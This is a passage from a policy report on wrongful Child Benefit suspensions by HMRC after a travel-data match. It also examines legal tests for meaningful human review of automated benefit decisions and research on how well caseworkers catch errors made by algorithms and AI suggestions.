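Newspapers had reported a higher share of eligible claimants than the auditors' 59%. *HMRC warning* (Laleye, 2025) gave 63%, based on a minister's answer that HMRC had verified 14,994 claims as eligible by the end of November. *HMRC restores 17000 child benefit claims after data sharing bungle* (PublicTechnology, 2026) gave 71% a month later. HMRC's permanent secretary, John-Paul Marks, had told MPs that 17,048 claimants had their payments back by the end of December, and that just under 5% of those suspended had so far been found non-compliant.

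The 5% figure was low because HMRC finished the eligible cases first. By the end of December it had completed 93% of the enquiries that confirmed a claim, but only 10% of those that found a claimant ineligible.

However, timing cannot explain why the number of eligible claimants later fell. According to the auditors' figures, HMRC had confirmed about 13,200 eligible claimants by the end of December, almost 3,900 fewer than the number of payments Marks had reported as resumed. Some payments may have restarted before staff finished the enquiry. HMRC also corrected its data. Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026) summarises a March 2026 letter in which Marks gave quality-assured figures of 9,600 incorrect claims out of 23,800, or 40%. The auditors' figure of 38% is slightly lower, mainly because HMRC had reopened 507 of its findings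 after claimants asked for a reconsideration.

The National Audit Office wrote in its press notice that "over 8000" eligible claimants had lost payments without warning, but the full count of people wrongly suspended is 14,156. The lower number apparently leaves out the people whom HMRC suspended and then cleared through payroll records.

### How the trouble came to light

HMRC did not directly measure how the rollout affected claimants, but it counted their telephone calls. In the week of 4 August 2025, it handled 14 calls, equal to 2% of the 646 open enquiries. In the week of 3 November, it handled 2,803 calls, or 19% of the 15,015 open enquiries.

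Calls reached 10% of open enquiries in mid-August, when fewer than 900 were open, and fell to 4% in mid-September as HMRC began to open cases much faster. They jumped to 13% in the week of 29 September and stayed at about that level for three more weeks. HMRC recognised around mid-October that it had to act. The following week was its busiest, with 5,240 new enquiries. After the week of 29 September, HMRC opened about 14,600 enquiries and suspended payment in all but about 370 of them.

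Meanwhile, complaints stayed flat. HMRC counted them across the whole of Child Benefit, so a problem affecting 24,000 families out of 6.9 million could easily have gone unnoticed in the total. A parent whose payment has stopped is also likely to ring the number on the letter before making a formal complaint. HMRC has since pointed to how little compensation it has paid, £3,200 to 51 people by April 2026, but this adds little evidence because compensation usually follows a complaint.

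HMRC had a better opportunity to catch the error during its slow start, when it opened about 2,000 enquiries in seven weeks. If it had run the payroll check on those before speeding up, it would probably have found that about a fifth of the people should never have received a letter.

HMRC could not tell the auditors how long it took on average to reinstate payments, because it had no data on how long each one took. The completion figures give some idea of the delays. About 3,400 eligible claimants still had open enquiries in mid-November, and about 1,000 still did at the end of December, when even the most recent suspensions were two months old. For a family with two children, two months of Child Benefit is nearly £400. Recording the dates each payment stopped and restarted would have let managers see these delays as they happened.

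### The American rule on matched data

The law usually bars American agencies from suspending a federal benefit because of an unverified match with another agency's records. The Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988 added this protection to the Privacy Act of 1974. Under the current U.S. Code, an agency must independently verify matched data before using it to suspend, cut, end or finally refuse a payment. It must also send the person its findings, explain how to contest them and wait until the time to reply has run out, which is 30 days unless the programme has its own limit.

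Verification means investigating the specific facts behind the proposed action. If the match concerns money, the agency has to confirm the amount, whether the person actually had access to it for their own use, and when they had it.

The American rule requires more than HMRC's payroll check did, even in the pilot. The officers looked for evidence that the match was wrong, and if they found none, HMRC suspended the payment. Under the American rule, a lack of payroll records would not have been enough, and HMRC would have needed some positive confirmation that the parent had moved abroad.

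Verification would not have protected Carol, because her £21,000 is real and hers to spend. Notice before suspension would have given her a chance to explain that most of it is compensation. The payroll check and the notice protect different people, so an agency cannot safely substitute one for the other.

The law also bars the agency that supplies the data from disclosing records for matching if it has reason to believe that the recipient is failing to verify matches or to notify people. In Britain, the Home Office had no such role, and HMRC did not have to tell it that the payroll check had moved.

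The American exceptions are substantial. An agency's Data Integrity Board, a panel of its senior officials, can waive verification if the data show only who received a federal benefit and how much, and the board is highly confident that the data are accurate. The Social Security Administration's *Privacy Act of 1974; Matching Program* announces a new match with civil service pension records that uses roughly this kind of data. The agency will use the match to reduce disability and other payments to people who also receive a civil service benefit. A waiver removes only the duty to verify, so the agency must still notify the person. Any agency can act sooner if waiting might endanger public health or safety.

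The rule exempts matches for tax administration and the health department's matches to find fraud, waste and abuse. It also generally exempts matches that use only an agency's own records. People on temporary visas are not covered, because the Act defines an individual as a citizen or lawful permanent resident.

The Trump administration has relaxed the paperwork for matching records but kept the duties to verify matches and notify the people affected. Agencies normally need a formal matching agreement before they exchange records. *Preventing Improper Payments and Protecting Privacy Through Do Not Pay* (Vought, 2025), a memo by the president's budget director, Russell Vought, sets out the terms of a four-year exemption from this requirement for the Do Not Pay screening system. The Treasury secretary authorised the exemption on 3 September 2025 (Federal Register, 2025). Under the memo, agencies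 must still verify matched information and give people a chance to contest it.

Agencies that use the exemption may still lose some useful information. A matching agreement must include whatever is known about the accuracy of the records, and it lapses after 18 months unless the agency renews it. Agencies using the exemption must instead sign a simpler data-sharing agreement that describes how they will verify matches, but the memo's list of minimum contents does not include accuracy. Staff who have to verify thousands of matches would benefit from knowing how often the source records are wrong.

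### An order of checks before contact

It makes sense to begin with checks that a computer can do cheaply and save experienced staff for the cases that remain. For a match like HMRC's, a reasonable order would be:

1. Remove cases in which the match wouldn't matter even if it were true. HMRC can do this for children born after the absence, crown servants posted abroad, and parents who have opted out of receiving payments.
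2. Remove cases that the source is known to get wrong, such as travel from Northern Ireland through Ireland. If a whole category of evidence is missing, as ferry and train journeys were, obtain it before using the matches.
3. Confirm that the record belongs to the claimant and falls within the period the body meant to search. Reading a few dozen matches in full should be enough to reveal that a 12-month search has become a five-year one.
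4. Look for evidence in the body's own files that the claim is correct. For HMRC this means payroll records and signs of entitlement under an international agreement. Good evidence closes the case, but a lack of it is no reason to stop payment.
5. Have a second person recheck a random sample of the decisions, including some cases that the first person cleared. If they often disagree, the instructions or the training need work before any letters go out.
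6. Send only as many letters as staff can deal with when the replies arrive.

If experienced staff are not available for the fourth step, the body should open fewer cases or train the staff it has. The National Audit Office recommends that HMRC reassess the risks, costs and benefits whenever it cannot staff an exercise as planned. Checking later doesn't save much work. HMRC still had to check the open cases, while also answering more than 22,500 calls during the rollout.

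HMRC has tested or is reviewing other sources for the fourth step, including self-employed people's tax returns, border entry records and data from credit reference agencies. It has not yet found one that reliably improves its assessment of where people live. Until it does, the letter may be the first real check on a self-employed parent's case. The letter should state which journey HMRC is asking about and what evidence would settle the matter, and HMRC should keep paying her during the time she has to reply.

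## What makes a human review count as a decision

HMRC said that staff, not software, had suspended the payments in its Child Benefit enquiries. Whether that matters legally depends on what the staff did. European and British data protection law gives people extra protection when a machine alone makes an important decision about them, but those rules don't apply if a person makes the decision. Someone who clicks "approve" without reading anything may not count as having made it, so lawmakers and courts have had to say how much the person must do.

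### When a score is itself the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, protects people from decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects, such as ending a benefit. *SCHUFA case CJEU rules on scope of Article 22*, a note by the law firm TLT, lists three exceptions: the person explicitly consents, the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, or EU or national law allows it. The last exception matters most to a benefit office, because a legislature can authorise the office to automate decisions if the law also contains suitable safeguards.

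In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled on what "solely" covers. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had scored a woman known in the case as OQ, and a bank had then refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision, but the court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it, according to *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen (CJEU)*, which quotes the ruling.

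The court relied on the German court's finding that a poor score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases", according to Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law. It also worried about a gap in protection. The GDPR entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision. If only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have had to explain the score, and the bank might not have known how SCHUFA calculated it. A claimant could face the same gap when a benefit office buys its risk scores from a supplier.

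Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* adds that the court read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if nobody objects. That helps claimants, who often don't know a score exists.

Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* interprets the judgment as applying even where bank staff took part in the decision, because they nearly always followed the score. This seems right, but the ruling concerns scores used to make, carry out or end a contract, and a benefit is not a contract. The reasoning would extend to benefits easily enough, although a court would have to rule that it does.

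A high rate of agreement is also hard to interpret. Suppose a caseworker agrees with 98 of every 100 detections. If the check has a precision of 98%, a careful reviewer would do the same. If its precision is 25%, like that of the invented system earlier, the caseworker is confirming at least 73 wrong detections. The rate therefore means little until the body has measured precision without relying on the same caseworker's decisions.

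The judgment does not seem to cover a score that only selects cases for a caseworker to examine freely. But if a high score almost always leads to a suspension, a court could treat the score as the decision to suspend, even if someone later reviews the claimant's entitlement properly.

### Britain's test of meaningful involvement

British courts may take the SCHUFA judgment into account, but it does not bind them because it came after Brexit. Parliament has since rewritten the British version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Erskine-Fox (2026) describes the change as a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system based on safeguards. The change took effect on 5 February 2026 and is not retroactive, so the old Article 22 still governs HMRC's suspensions of 2025.

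Under the new law, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Such a decision can still be lawful, but the body has to tell the person about it and let them make representations, contest it and have a human intervene. If the decision uses health data or other sensitive information, the body also needs either the person's explicit consent or a substantial public interest condition together with a legal basis for the decision or a contract that makes it necessary. Incapacity and disability claims contain a lot of health data, so these stricter rules could apply to many of the people least able to contest a mistake.

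The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, has explained what it expects of the human. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from 31 March, wants a reviewer who:

- assesses the decision at a point when the review can still change it
- can influence the outcome, with the discretion and authority to alter it
- has enough training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks
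- takes into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The reviewer should meet these criteria in every case. Spot checks are not enough, because unchecked decisions still have no human involvement. The organisation should also record what the reviewer did.

Human involvement has to come before the body applies a decision to someone. If an official stopped a parent's Child Benefit without properly looking at the case, a payroll check several weeks later could not make the suspension a human decision. The ICO says that freezing a bank account over suspected fraud can be significant enough for the rules to apply, so a suspension is likely to be significant enough too.

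Fixed rules are harder to classify. Under the draft, a system makes no decision of its own when it simply applies a rule that a human has already set, such as which payment cards a shop accepts. The £16,000 savings limit looks similar, so on a generous reading DWP's computer could end Carol's award and DWP could say that whoever set the limit had made the decision. Yet the draft also says that designing a system does not count as meaningful involvement in its decisions. The better view is that Carol's entitlement depends on where her money came from, so someone has to evaluate her circumstances. A body should not be able to avoid the rules by skipping that evaluation, but the draft does not clearly say so.

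The law firm Hogan Lovells (2026) reported that the consultation would close on 29 May and that the ICO expected to publish final guidance in the summer, so some of this wording may have changed. Clearer guidance is needed, as the ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) cites evidence that organisations put meaningful human involvement into practice inconsistently.

### When oversight is an extra duty

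Under the data protection rules, a decision with enough human involvement falls outside the provisions on automated decisions. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems* explains that under the EU's AI Act, by contrast, adding a human cannot change a system's classification as high-risk. Human oversight is one of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

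The Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI* (2026) cover this category over several pages. On a related page, the Commission gives examples of tools that fall outside the category. One uses anonymised data to suggest support services and fill in application forms, and another recommends only which office or official should assess a claim.

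A fraud score is harder to classify. If an agency uses it to find awards to cut or reclaim, the system seems to belong in the high-risk category, even though the agency could argue that the score merely picks out claims for someone to examine. The system is then choosing whose entitlement to question, which is very different from choosing the official who handles the case.

Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the developer must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or reverse its recommendations. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A benefit office that discouraged staff from overriding the system would therefore not satisfy the Act, even if the system allowed them to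 do so.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to bring older systems into line. McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* notes that the substantive obligations are the same. Until the duties apply, many European claimants will have to rely mainly on Article 22 and their own country's administrative law.

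American federal agencies already have oversight duties under M-25-21, a memorandum issued in April 2025 by OMB, the White House budget office. OMB treats AI as high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision with legal or significant effects, even if a human oversees the decision. It presumes that AI is high-impact when an agency relies on it to decide benefit eligibility, detect fraud against public services or impose benefit penalties.

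The agency must test a high-impact system in advance, assess its effects, monitor it, train its operators and arrange suitable human oversight. It must also give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate". It can use its existing appeals process for this. The agency can waive a requirement if meeting it would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. Otherwise, it must stop using a system that doesn't comply.

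Friedler and Selbst (2025), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, stress how much of this the Trump administration retained from its predecessor's policy. (Friedler contributed to the earlier memo.) M-25-21 was still the controlling policy in August 2026, when Kupor (2026), the director of the government's personnel office, issued advice on applying it to recruitment in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*. Kupor calls the test "functional, not formal". If an official examines the underlying record and reaches an independent conclusion, the AI's output is generally not a principal basis for the decision. If officials merely ratify the output, it is a principal basis, whatever the written procedure. Kupor's advice is not an official OMB ruling and does not cover benefits, but the same test makes sense for caseworkers.

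Agencies classify their own systems, which gives them some room to avoid the duties that apply to high-impact ones. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a campaign group, told FedScoop that agencies have often concluded that a tool isn't high-impact if it doesn't directly make a decision (*OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use*). Around the compliance deadline of 3 April 2026, the Department of Energy reclassified two Copilot assistants as not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. That may well be correct for an office assistant. It would be more troubling if a benefit agency reclassified a fraud score on the grounds that a caseworker signs the final letter.

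Both sets of AI rules also do not cover some of the systems that have done the most harm. M-25-21 excludes systems that follow only human-defined rules, and the AI Act's definition of AI is not meant to cover them either. HMRC's travel check would probably fall outside both, because it needed no machine learning.

### The conditions for a real review

The various tests point to much the same working conditions:

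| Condition | In Carol's case | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Authority to disagree | The caseworker can leave her award in payment | ICO draft; AI Act |
| Evidence and the reason for the flag | The caseworker sees the bank's report and everything Carol has declared | ICO draft; Kupor, for hiring |
| Enough time | The caseworker can read the file and ask about the compensation | Implied, with no minimum |
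| Training for the judgement | The caseworker knows which savings the rules ignore | ICO draft; OMB; AI Act |
| Recorded reasons | The file explains why the £17,500 does or doesn't count | Kupor, for hiring; the ICO draft asks for a record of involvement |

Time is the easiest condition to neglect because no rule here sets a minimum. A caseworker with a seven-hour day and 200 cases has about two minutes for each. If it takes ten minutes to open the file, read the claimant's declarations and look for a disregard, the caseworker can review 42. A manager who still expects 200 makes proper review impossible, however good the training is. The law can address this indirectly, since a reviewer who had no time to read the evidence can't have taken it into account. An inspector could check for this by comparing how long each file was open with how much material it contained.

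A record of involvement is useful but fairly easy to produce, since a computer can log that a named official opened Carol's case at 10:14 and confirmed the outcome at 10:15. Reasons are harder to fake. Kupor warns that an AI system's output is still the basis for a decision if the official's recorded rationale only restates it. By that standard, "Savings over limit" would be inadequate. "Claimant says £17,500 is compensation, award letter seen, disregard applied" shows that somebody considered the point that decided the case.

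Caseworkers can also lose their authority in practice. If a caseworker needs a manager's permission to continue an award but not to end it, the manager holds much of the discretion. A body that relies on the caseworker's review should check how often managers refuse permission.

### Three reviewers

Suppose that a system has proposed ending Carol's award, and that three invented officials might handle her case.

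Joan receives a list of 200 claimants each morning, with "savings over limit, end award" beside every name. She can remove a name, but she has no access to the files and usually approves the whole list within an hour, or about 18 seconds per claimant. Her review would almost certainly fail the ICO's test because she can't consider the relevant evidence. Under the reasoning in SCHUFA, the system's output would probably still be the decision despite her approval, and under Kupor's approach she is merely ratifying it. Letting her examine every tenth file properly would not help the claimants whose files she didn't examine.

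Derek opens each case and confirms that the name, date of birth and account number belong to the claimant and that the balance is above £16,000. These checks would protect someone whose record DWP had confused with another person's. They wouldn't help Carol, who does have £21,000 in her account, because Derek's instructions don't allow him to ask where the money came from.

Whether Derek passes depends on what happens next. If Carol gets a letter asking about her savings and keeps her payments, he has probably done enough, and sending the letter may not be a significant decision. If his check ends her award, he probably fails, because he has verified the system's input without exercising any discretion over her entitlement. One of the ICO's examples makes this less certain. An automated clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, a manager reviews the data and issues a warning,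 and the ICO counts this as meaningful involvement. The ICO doesn't say whether the manager asked why the employee was late, so a body could argue that Derek does as much as the manager. A suspension is the hardest case, because the law is unclear about how much of Carol's entitlement an official must consider before stopping her money for a few weeks.

Nasreen has the whole file and knows why the system flagged it. She asks Carol about the balance, reads the compensation letter, applies the disregard and records her reasons. She would probably pass all the tests, even if she agreed with the system in most other cases. If Carol did not reply, Nasreen would have less evidence, but she could still look for an earlier declaration or try another way of contacting Carol before stopping payment.

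Nasreen's review can pass even if she is wrong. If she misunderstood the disregard and ended the award, that would still be a human decision, and Carol would have to challenge it as she would any other official's mistake.

### The objection that a nominal human protects the system

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that such policies can do harm. He examined 41 of them and found that they rely on people to spot and correct an algorithm's mistakes, which the evidence suggests people do badly. The policies can then make a faulty system seem legitimate. An agency can answer criticism by pointing to the official who makes the final decision, and if something goes wrong, it can blame that official instead of the managers who bought the system.

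Joan's job shows how this could happen, but the objection also applies to Nasreen. Even if most of her queue is false positives, the rules on solely automated decisions don't apply because she is involved, so those rules give her employer no reason to improve the check. Kupor's reading of the American policy creates a similar problem, because a good enough review means that the system isn't high-impact and the agency doesn't have to test it in advance.

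One reply is that lawmakers can require human review without letting it replace other safeguards. The AI Act does this, since a high-risk system remains high-risk whoever reviews its output. In principle, this largely answers the objection for the systems the Act covers, once its duties apply.

SCHUFA and the British test were designed to catch people like Joan, but somebody has to find her first. Carol would receive the same letter whether an official had spent 18 seconds or an hour on her case. Unless the regulator inspects how caseworkers work, a body with a nominal reviewer runs little risk of being caught.

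Removing the human would also be a mistake. Someone has to be able to hear that the £17,500 is compensation. Michigan wrote human verification into its unemployment law after a largely automated system had wrongly accused claimants of fraud. Green, who does not propose removing people either, wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, to produce evidence that their proposed form of oversight works, and to submit both for public approval before adopting the algorithm.

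It is reasonable to demand this evidence for a system that can stop thousands of payments, even though public approval could be slow and a small benefit office might struggle to produce the evidence for every minor rule it uses. During a pilot, the office could mix cases with known answers into its reviewers' normal queue and count how many wrong detections they overturn. If they overturn few, better training or more time might help, but the office has no good basis for telling claimants that human review will protect them until it has shown that these changes work.

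## How often caseworkers catch the system's errors

Caseworkers can miss a system's errors even when they have the whole file, plenty of time and full authority to disagree with it. Researchers have measured how often this happens mainly by planting errors in experiments, so they know the right answers. A few have studied real offices, where the stakes are higher but it is harder to establish who was right.

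### Caseworkers with AI suggestions

In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) recruited 125 caseworkers in Los Angeles from nonprofit organisations that help people claim benefits. Each caseworker answered 45 multiple-choice questions about food stamps, on topics that government staff often get wrong. A control group of 31 worked alone, and the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers fixed the suggestions in advance, with accuracy ranging from 53% for the least accurate chatbot to 100% for the best.

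Caseworkers who saw suggestions got 70% of the questions right, compared with 49% for those who worked unaided. But on the 35 questions for which some participants saw a wrong suggestion, seeing one lowered accuracy by 18 percentage points from the control group's 38%. Wrong suggestions cut accuracy by about two-thirds on the easy questions, even though most caseworkers could answer these unaided and so knew enough to catch the errors. Only four of the 35 questions were easy, so the exact size of that drop is uncertain.

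The caseworkers' estimates of the chatbot's accuracy had almost no correlation with its true accuracy (0.04), and they reported following about 70% of its suggestions regardless of quality. They also rejected a lot of good advice, answering only 65% of the hard questions correctly even when the chatbot was always right. Automation bias therefore explains only part of the result, and a general warning to trust the chatbot less would have prevented some mistakes and caused others.

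An office that looked only at averages could easily miss this. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers*, an evaluation of a Los Angeles chatbot for caseworkers, reports that the chatbot improved their accuracy by an average of 40%. That figure appears to be the same 21-point gain divided by 49%, and it combines the effects of right and wrong suggestions.

A government caseworker with a file and ten minutes might well do better than the participants, who advise claimants but don't decide claims and have less training on food stamps than government staff. Participants typically spent about 37 seconds on a question, and 37% failed an attention check. Gosciak and colleagues kept those who failed because divided attention is normal in the job, and got similar results without them.

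AI help can make people more accurate without making them much better at spotting the AI's mistakes. In an experiment reported in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), one form of help raised accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the 46 questions the AI had answered correctly. On the 76 it had got wrong, the help did no measurable harm, and accuracy rose by 5.3 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

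Caseworkers' working conditions may matter more than the tool they use. In *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) tested a language model that drafts follow-up questions for staff who decide unemployment claims in Colorado. Eight adjudicators worked through 200 past claims, using the tool in some weeks and not in others. All eight called it useful, but it saved them an average of only four seconds per claim, a difference that could be due to chance. Quality reviewers who did not know which drafts came from the tool showed no clear preference for them.

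The same reviewers preferred the questions that adjudicators wrote unaided during the trial to the ones Colorado had originally sent, by 56% to 26%. The adjudicators in the trial may have been better than average. They also had no backlog, and they may have taken more care because they knew researchers were watching. If any of these explains the result, a trial is likely to overstate how well an office's staff will do in an ordinary week. The model in this trial was a small open one from 2024, and a newer one might have helped the adjudicators more.

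### Following advice for the wrong reasons

People may also follow or reject advice for reasons mostly unrelated to its quality. In a study for the EU's Joint Research Centre, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a fair AI or a discriminatory one. The participants were equally likely to follow either.

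The participants may not have noticed the discrimination, or may have paid little attention to the advice. EU Policy Lab (2024), part of the research centre, wrote that they had "largely ignored AI advice". EU Policy Lab (2025) later stressed that they were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, and concluded that oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination. The advice had some influence, since the fair AI reduced gender bias but did not eliminate it. This implies that a caseworker in a benefit office who often disagrees with the system is not necessarily correcting its errors.

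One worry is selective adherence, the tendency to follow a system's output more readily when it fits a stereotype about the person. A caseworker who distrusts foreign claimants might carefully check a flag on a British claimant but accept the same flag on a Polish one. Experiments have not settled how common this is. In one experiment in the Netherlands, participants were more inclined to accept a prediction that a teacher would perform poorly when the teacher belonged to a stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert. A later experiment with Dutch civil servants did not find this pattern, perhaps because a recent scandal over childcare benefits had made them more alert to discrimination.

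### Errors in real cases

In August 2016, child protection hotline staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, began using a score from 1 to 20 to help them decide which reports to investigate. A software fault set some of the inputs to zero, so staff sometimes saw the wrong score. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used data on 11,802 referrals to calculate the correct scores and compare them with staff decisions.

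The cases with the highest predicted risk carried a "mandatory" label, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to leave one uninvestigated. They investigated 66% of the cases with this label but only 57% of those labeled by mistake, so they rejected 43% of the wrong labels despite the extra step. They may have been right to investigate the other 57%, because the phone call itself may have justified a visit and many of the wrong scores were close to the right ones.

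Staff were better at noticing when a risk score was too low than when it was too high. Where the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the cases whose score should have been higher, and about 30% of the rest. Investigators later accepted more than half of the first group for services, compared with 15% of the second, which suggests that the staff had judged well. When the displayed score was too high, staff made a similar correction only in the top band. False positives in a benefit office also overstate risk, so these results offer claimants limited reassurance.

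De-Arteaga and colleagues think the staff caught errors because they could still look up the original records, had time to do so, and had learned to judge calls before the score existed. They could not test these explanations with their data. If the last one is right, staff will catch fewer errors as offices replace experienced workers with people who have never worked without the score.

A randomised trial of a similar tool has since given stronger evidence that people can use a score well. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, followed 4,681 children in a Colorado county whose families were reported to child protection between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of about five social workers decided which families to investigate. For about half of the families, chosen at random, the teams could look up a risk score, and they did so in at least 73% of those cases.

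Children in the families with available scores had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. The teams did not carry out more investigations overall, and they did not simply investigate the children with the highest scores. On a broader index of harm, the improvement was small and only just statistically significant (p = 0.046). Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams did better than a rule based on the score alone would have. The researchers could not run such a rule for legal and practical reasons, so this estimate relies on modelling.

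The trial's measure is much better than a count of agreements with the score, since hospital records are independent of both the tool and the team. But the teams had advantages that few benefit caseworkers share. The score summarised a family's history and ignored the new allegation, so the team always had important information that the tool did not use. A caseworker who has a bank balance and no statement from the claimant may have no more information than the system used to flag the claimant.

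In 2014 Poland's job centres introduced a tool that sorted unemployed people by "employment potential". According to HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research, it put 2% of them in the first of three profiles, 65% in the second and 33% in the third, and the profile determined what help they could apply for. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, argue that the system excluded many people from help and deprived them of a right of appeal. That made the clerk's power to reject the result especially important.

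Clerks overrode the system's result in just under 1 in 100 cases, according to early statistics cited in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*. Most clerks lacked the time to consider the result in detail, and they feared trouble with supervisors if someone later questioned an override. The government eventually decided to scrap the system.

### What an override rate leaves out

The clerks' explanations suggest that many of them were not really reviewing anything. Their low override rate alone could not have shown this, because careful clerks would also rarely override an accurate system. A high override rate is just as ambiguous.

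Take the invented benefit office from earlier, with 1,600 true detections and 4,900 false positives. Suppose its reviewers clear 70% of the false positives and uphold 95% of the true detections. They will make 1,470 wrong adverse decisions and 1,520 right ones, so nearly half the people they decide against will have done nothing wrong. The result depends heavily on how many false positives they clear:

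| False positives cleared | Wrong adverse decisions | Right adverse decisions | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2,450 | 1,520 | 62% |
| 70% | 1,470 | 1,520 | 49% |
| 90% | 490 | 1,520 | 24% |
| 97% | 147 | 1,520 | 9% |

Staff in Allegheny County rejected 43% of the wrong labels, so clearing 70% would be good by comparison. If the office cleared only 43%, about 65% of its adverse decisions would be wrong, though the comparison is rough.

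The office could also improve the check. If the system flagged 1% of correct claims instead of 5%, the same reviewers would make 294 wrong adverse decisions, or 16% of the total. To achieve that through review alone, they would have to clear 94% of the original false positives.

In the original example, the reviewers override 3,510 of the 6,500 detections, or 54%. A reviewer who cleared 54% of cases at random would make 2,254 wrong adverse decisions and only 736 right ones, but a manager who watched only the override rate could not distinguish that reviewer from the original ones.

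### Telling careful reviewers from careless ones

An audit of cleared cases would quickly distinguish these two reviewers. In a sample of 100 cleared cases from each, about two of the careful reviewer's should turn out to be wrong claims, compared with about 25 of the random reviewer's.

That audit would reveal little about the Polish clerks, who cleared almost nobody. To check a passive reviewer, the office has to sample the decisions that the reviewer upheld. The auditors also need better evidence than the reviewer had. If Carol's file still contains no record of her compensation when they reread it, they will repeat the mistake, so in some cases they will have to contact the claimant or obtain documents.

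An office can test reviewers more directly by adding cases with known answers to their normal queue. It has to include true detections as well as false positives, because otherwise a reviewer who cleared every case would get a perfect score. Closed cases with new names and dates are convenient test cases, provided someone stops the result before a letter goes to a real person.

One reviewer will rarely see enough seeded cases for a reliable score. If Derek clears 14 of 20 false positives, his true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 88%. If the whole office clears 140 of 200, the range narrows to about 63% to 76%. So the test is a good way to judge an office's procedures, but a poor way to rank its staff unless it runs for a long time. The seeded cases must also look ordinary, because people may work more carefully when they know someone is watching, as the Colorado trial suggests.

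In a blind second review, another caseworker decides the same case without seeing the first decision. The Colorado researchers used a version of this to judge the quality of follow-up questions. They randomly assigned each of the 200 claims to four adjudicators. Six quality staff and managers then made 1,598 comparisons between drafts without knowing where each came from. The researchers found large differences between adjudicators, which an office could not see from one person's files.

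When two reviewers often disagree, at least one of them is often wrong. But they can also agree and both be wrong, because they misunderstood the same rule or worked from the same incomplete file. Blind second review is therefore better at revealing inconsistency than at measuring accuracy, though it is cheap and does not require cases with known answers.

### Ways to improve a review

Letting caseworkers judge the evidence before they see the score may help them catch errors, but the support for this is only indirect. In the child protection trial, someone read the whole allegation aloud before the team looked up the score. Grimon and Mills did not compare this with the reverse order, so it is unclear how much the order contributed to the trial's results. DWP never shows employees the score for an advance request, but its published figures don't isolate the effect of hiding it.

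This order suits risk scores better than fixed rules. A score of 18 gives a caseworker no fact to investigate, so seeing it late or never does little harm. When a rule or data match flags a case, the caseworker has to check the reason for the flag. If Nasreen didn't know that the bank had reported £21,000, she might read Carol's whole file and never think to ask about savings.

Researchers have tested whether people answer more accurately when they are given reasons for an AI's answer, though not on benefit claims. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) compared several kinds of support on questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The AI alone was right 60% of the time. People who saw only its answer got 48.5% right, and adding the AI's estimated probability did not help (47%). People given an explanation written by a language model got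 72.5% right.

With the explanations, people agreed with 89.2% of the AI's correct answers and corrected 47.5% of its wrong ones. That was the highest correction rate of any kind of support in the test, but people still failed to correct more than half of the errors. Unlike an LSAT question, a claimant's file may not contain everything needed to reach the right answer, so an accurate explanation of why £21,000 exceeds the savings limit would not help Carol.

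Explanations could make reviewers less careful. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that if the hotline tool had displayed the data behind its scores, staff might have spotted the fault, or they might have trusted the display and stopped looking at the original records. Gosciak and colleagues suggest quoting the relevant policy word for word so that caseworkers can check a suggestion against it, and they are testing whether this improves accuracy. The equivalent for a detection would be to show the source record alongside the exceptions that might apply.

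None of these studies tested requiring caseworkers to give written reasons for their decisions. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite earlier research in which people showed less automation bias when they had to account for their decisions, so such a requirement might help. But caseworkers would have to justify agreeing with the system as well as overriding it, or agreeing would remain easier.

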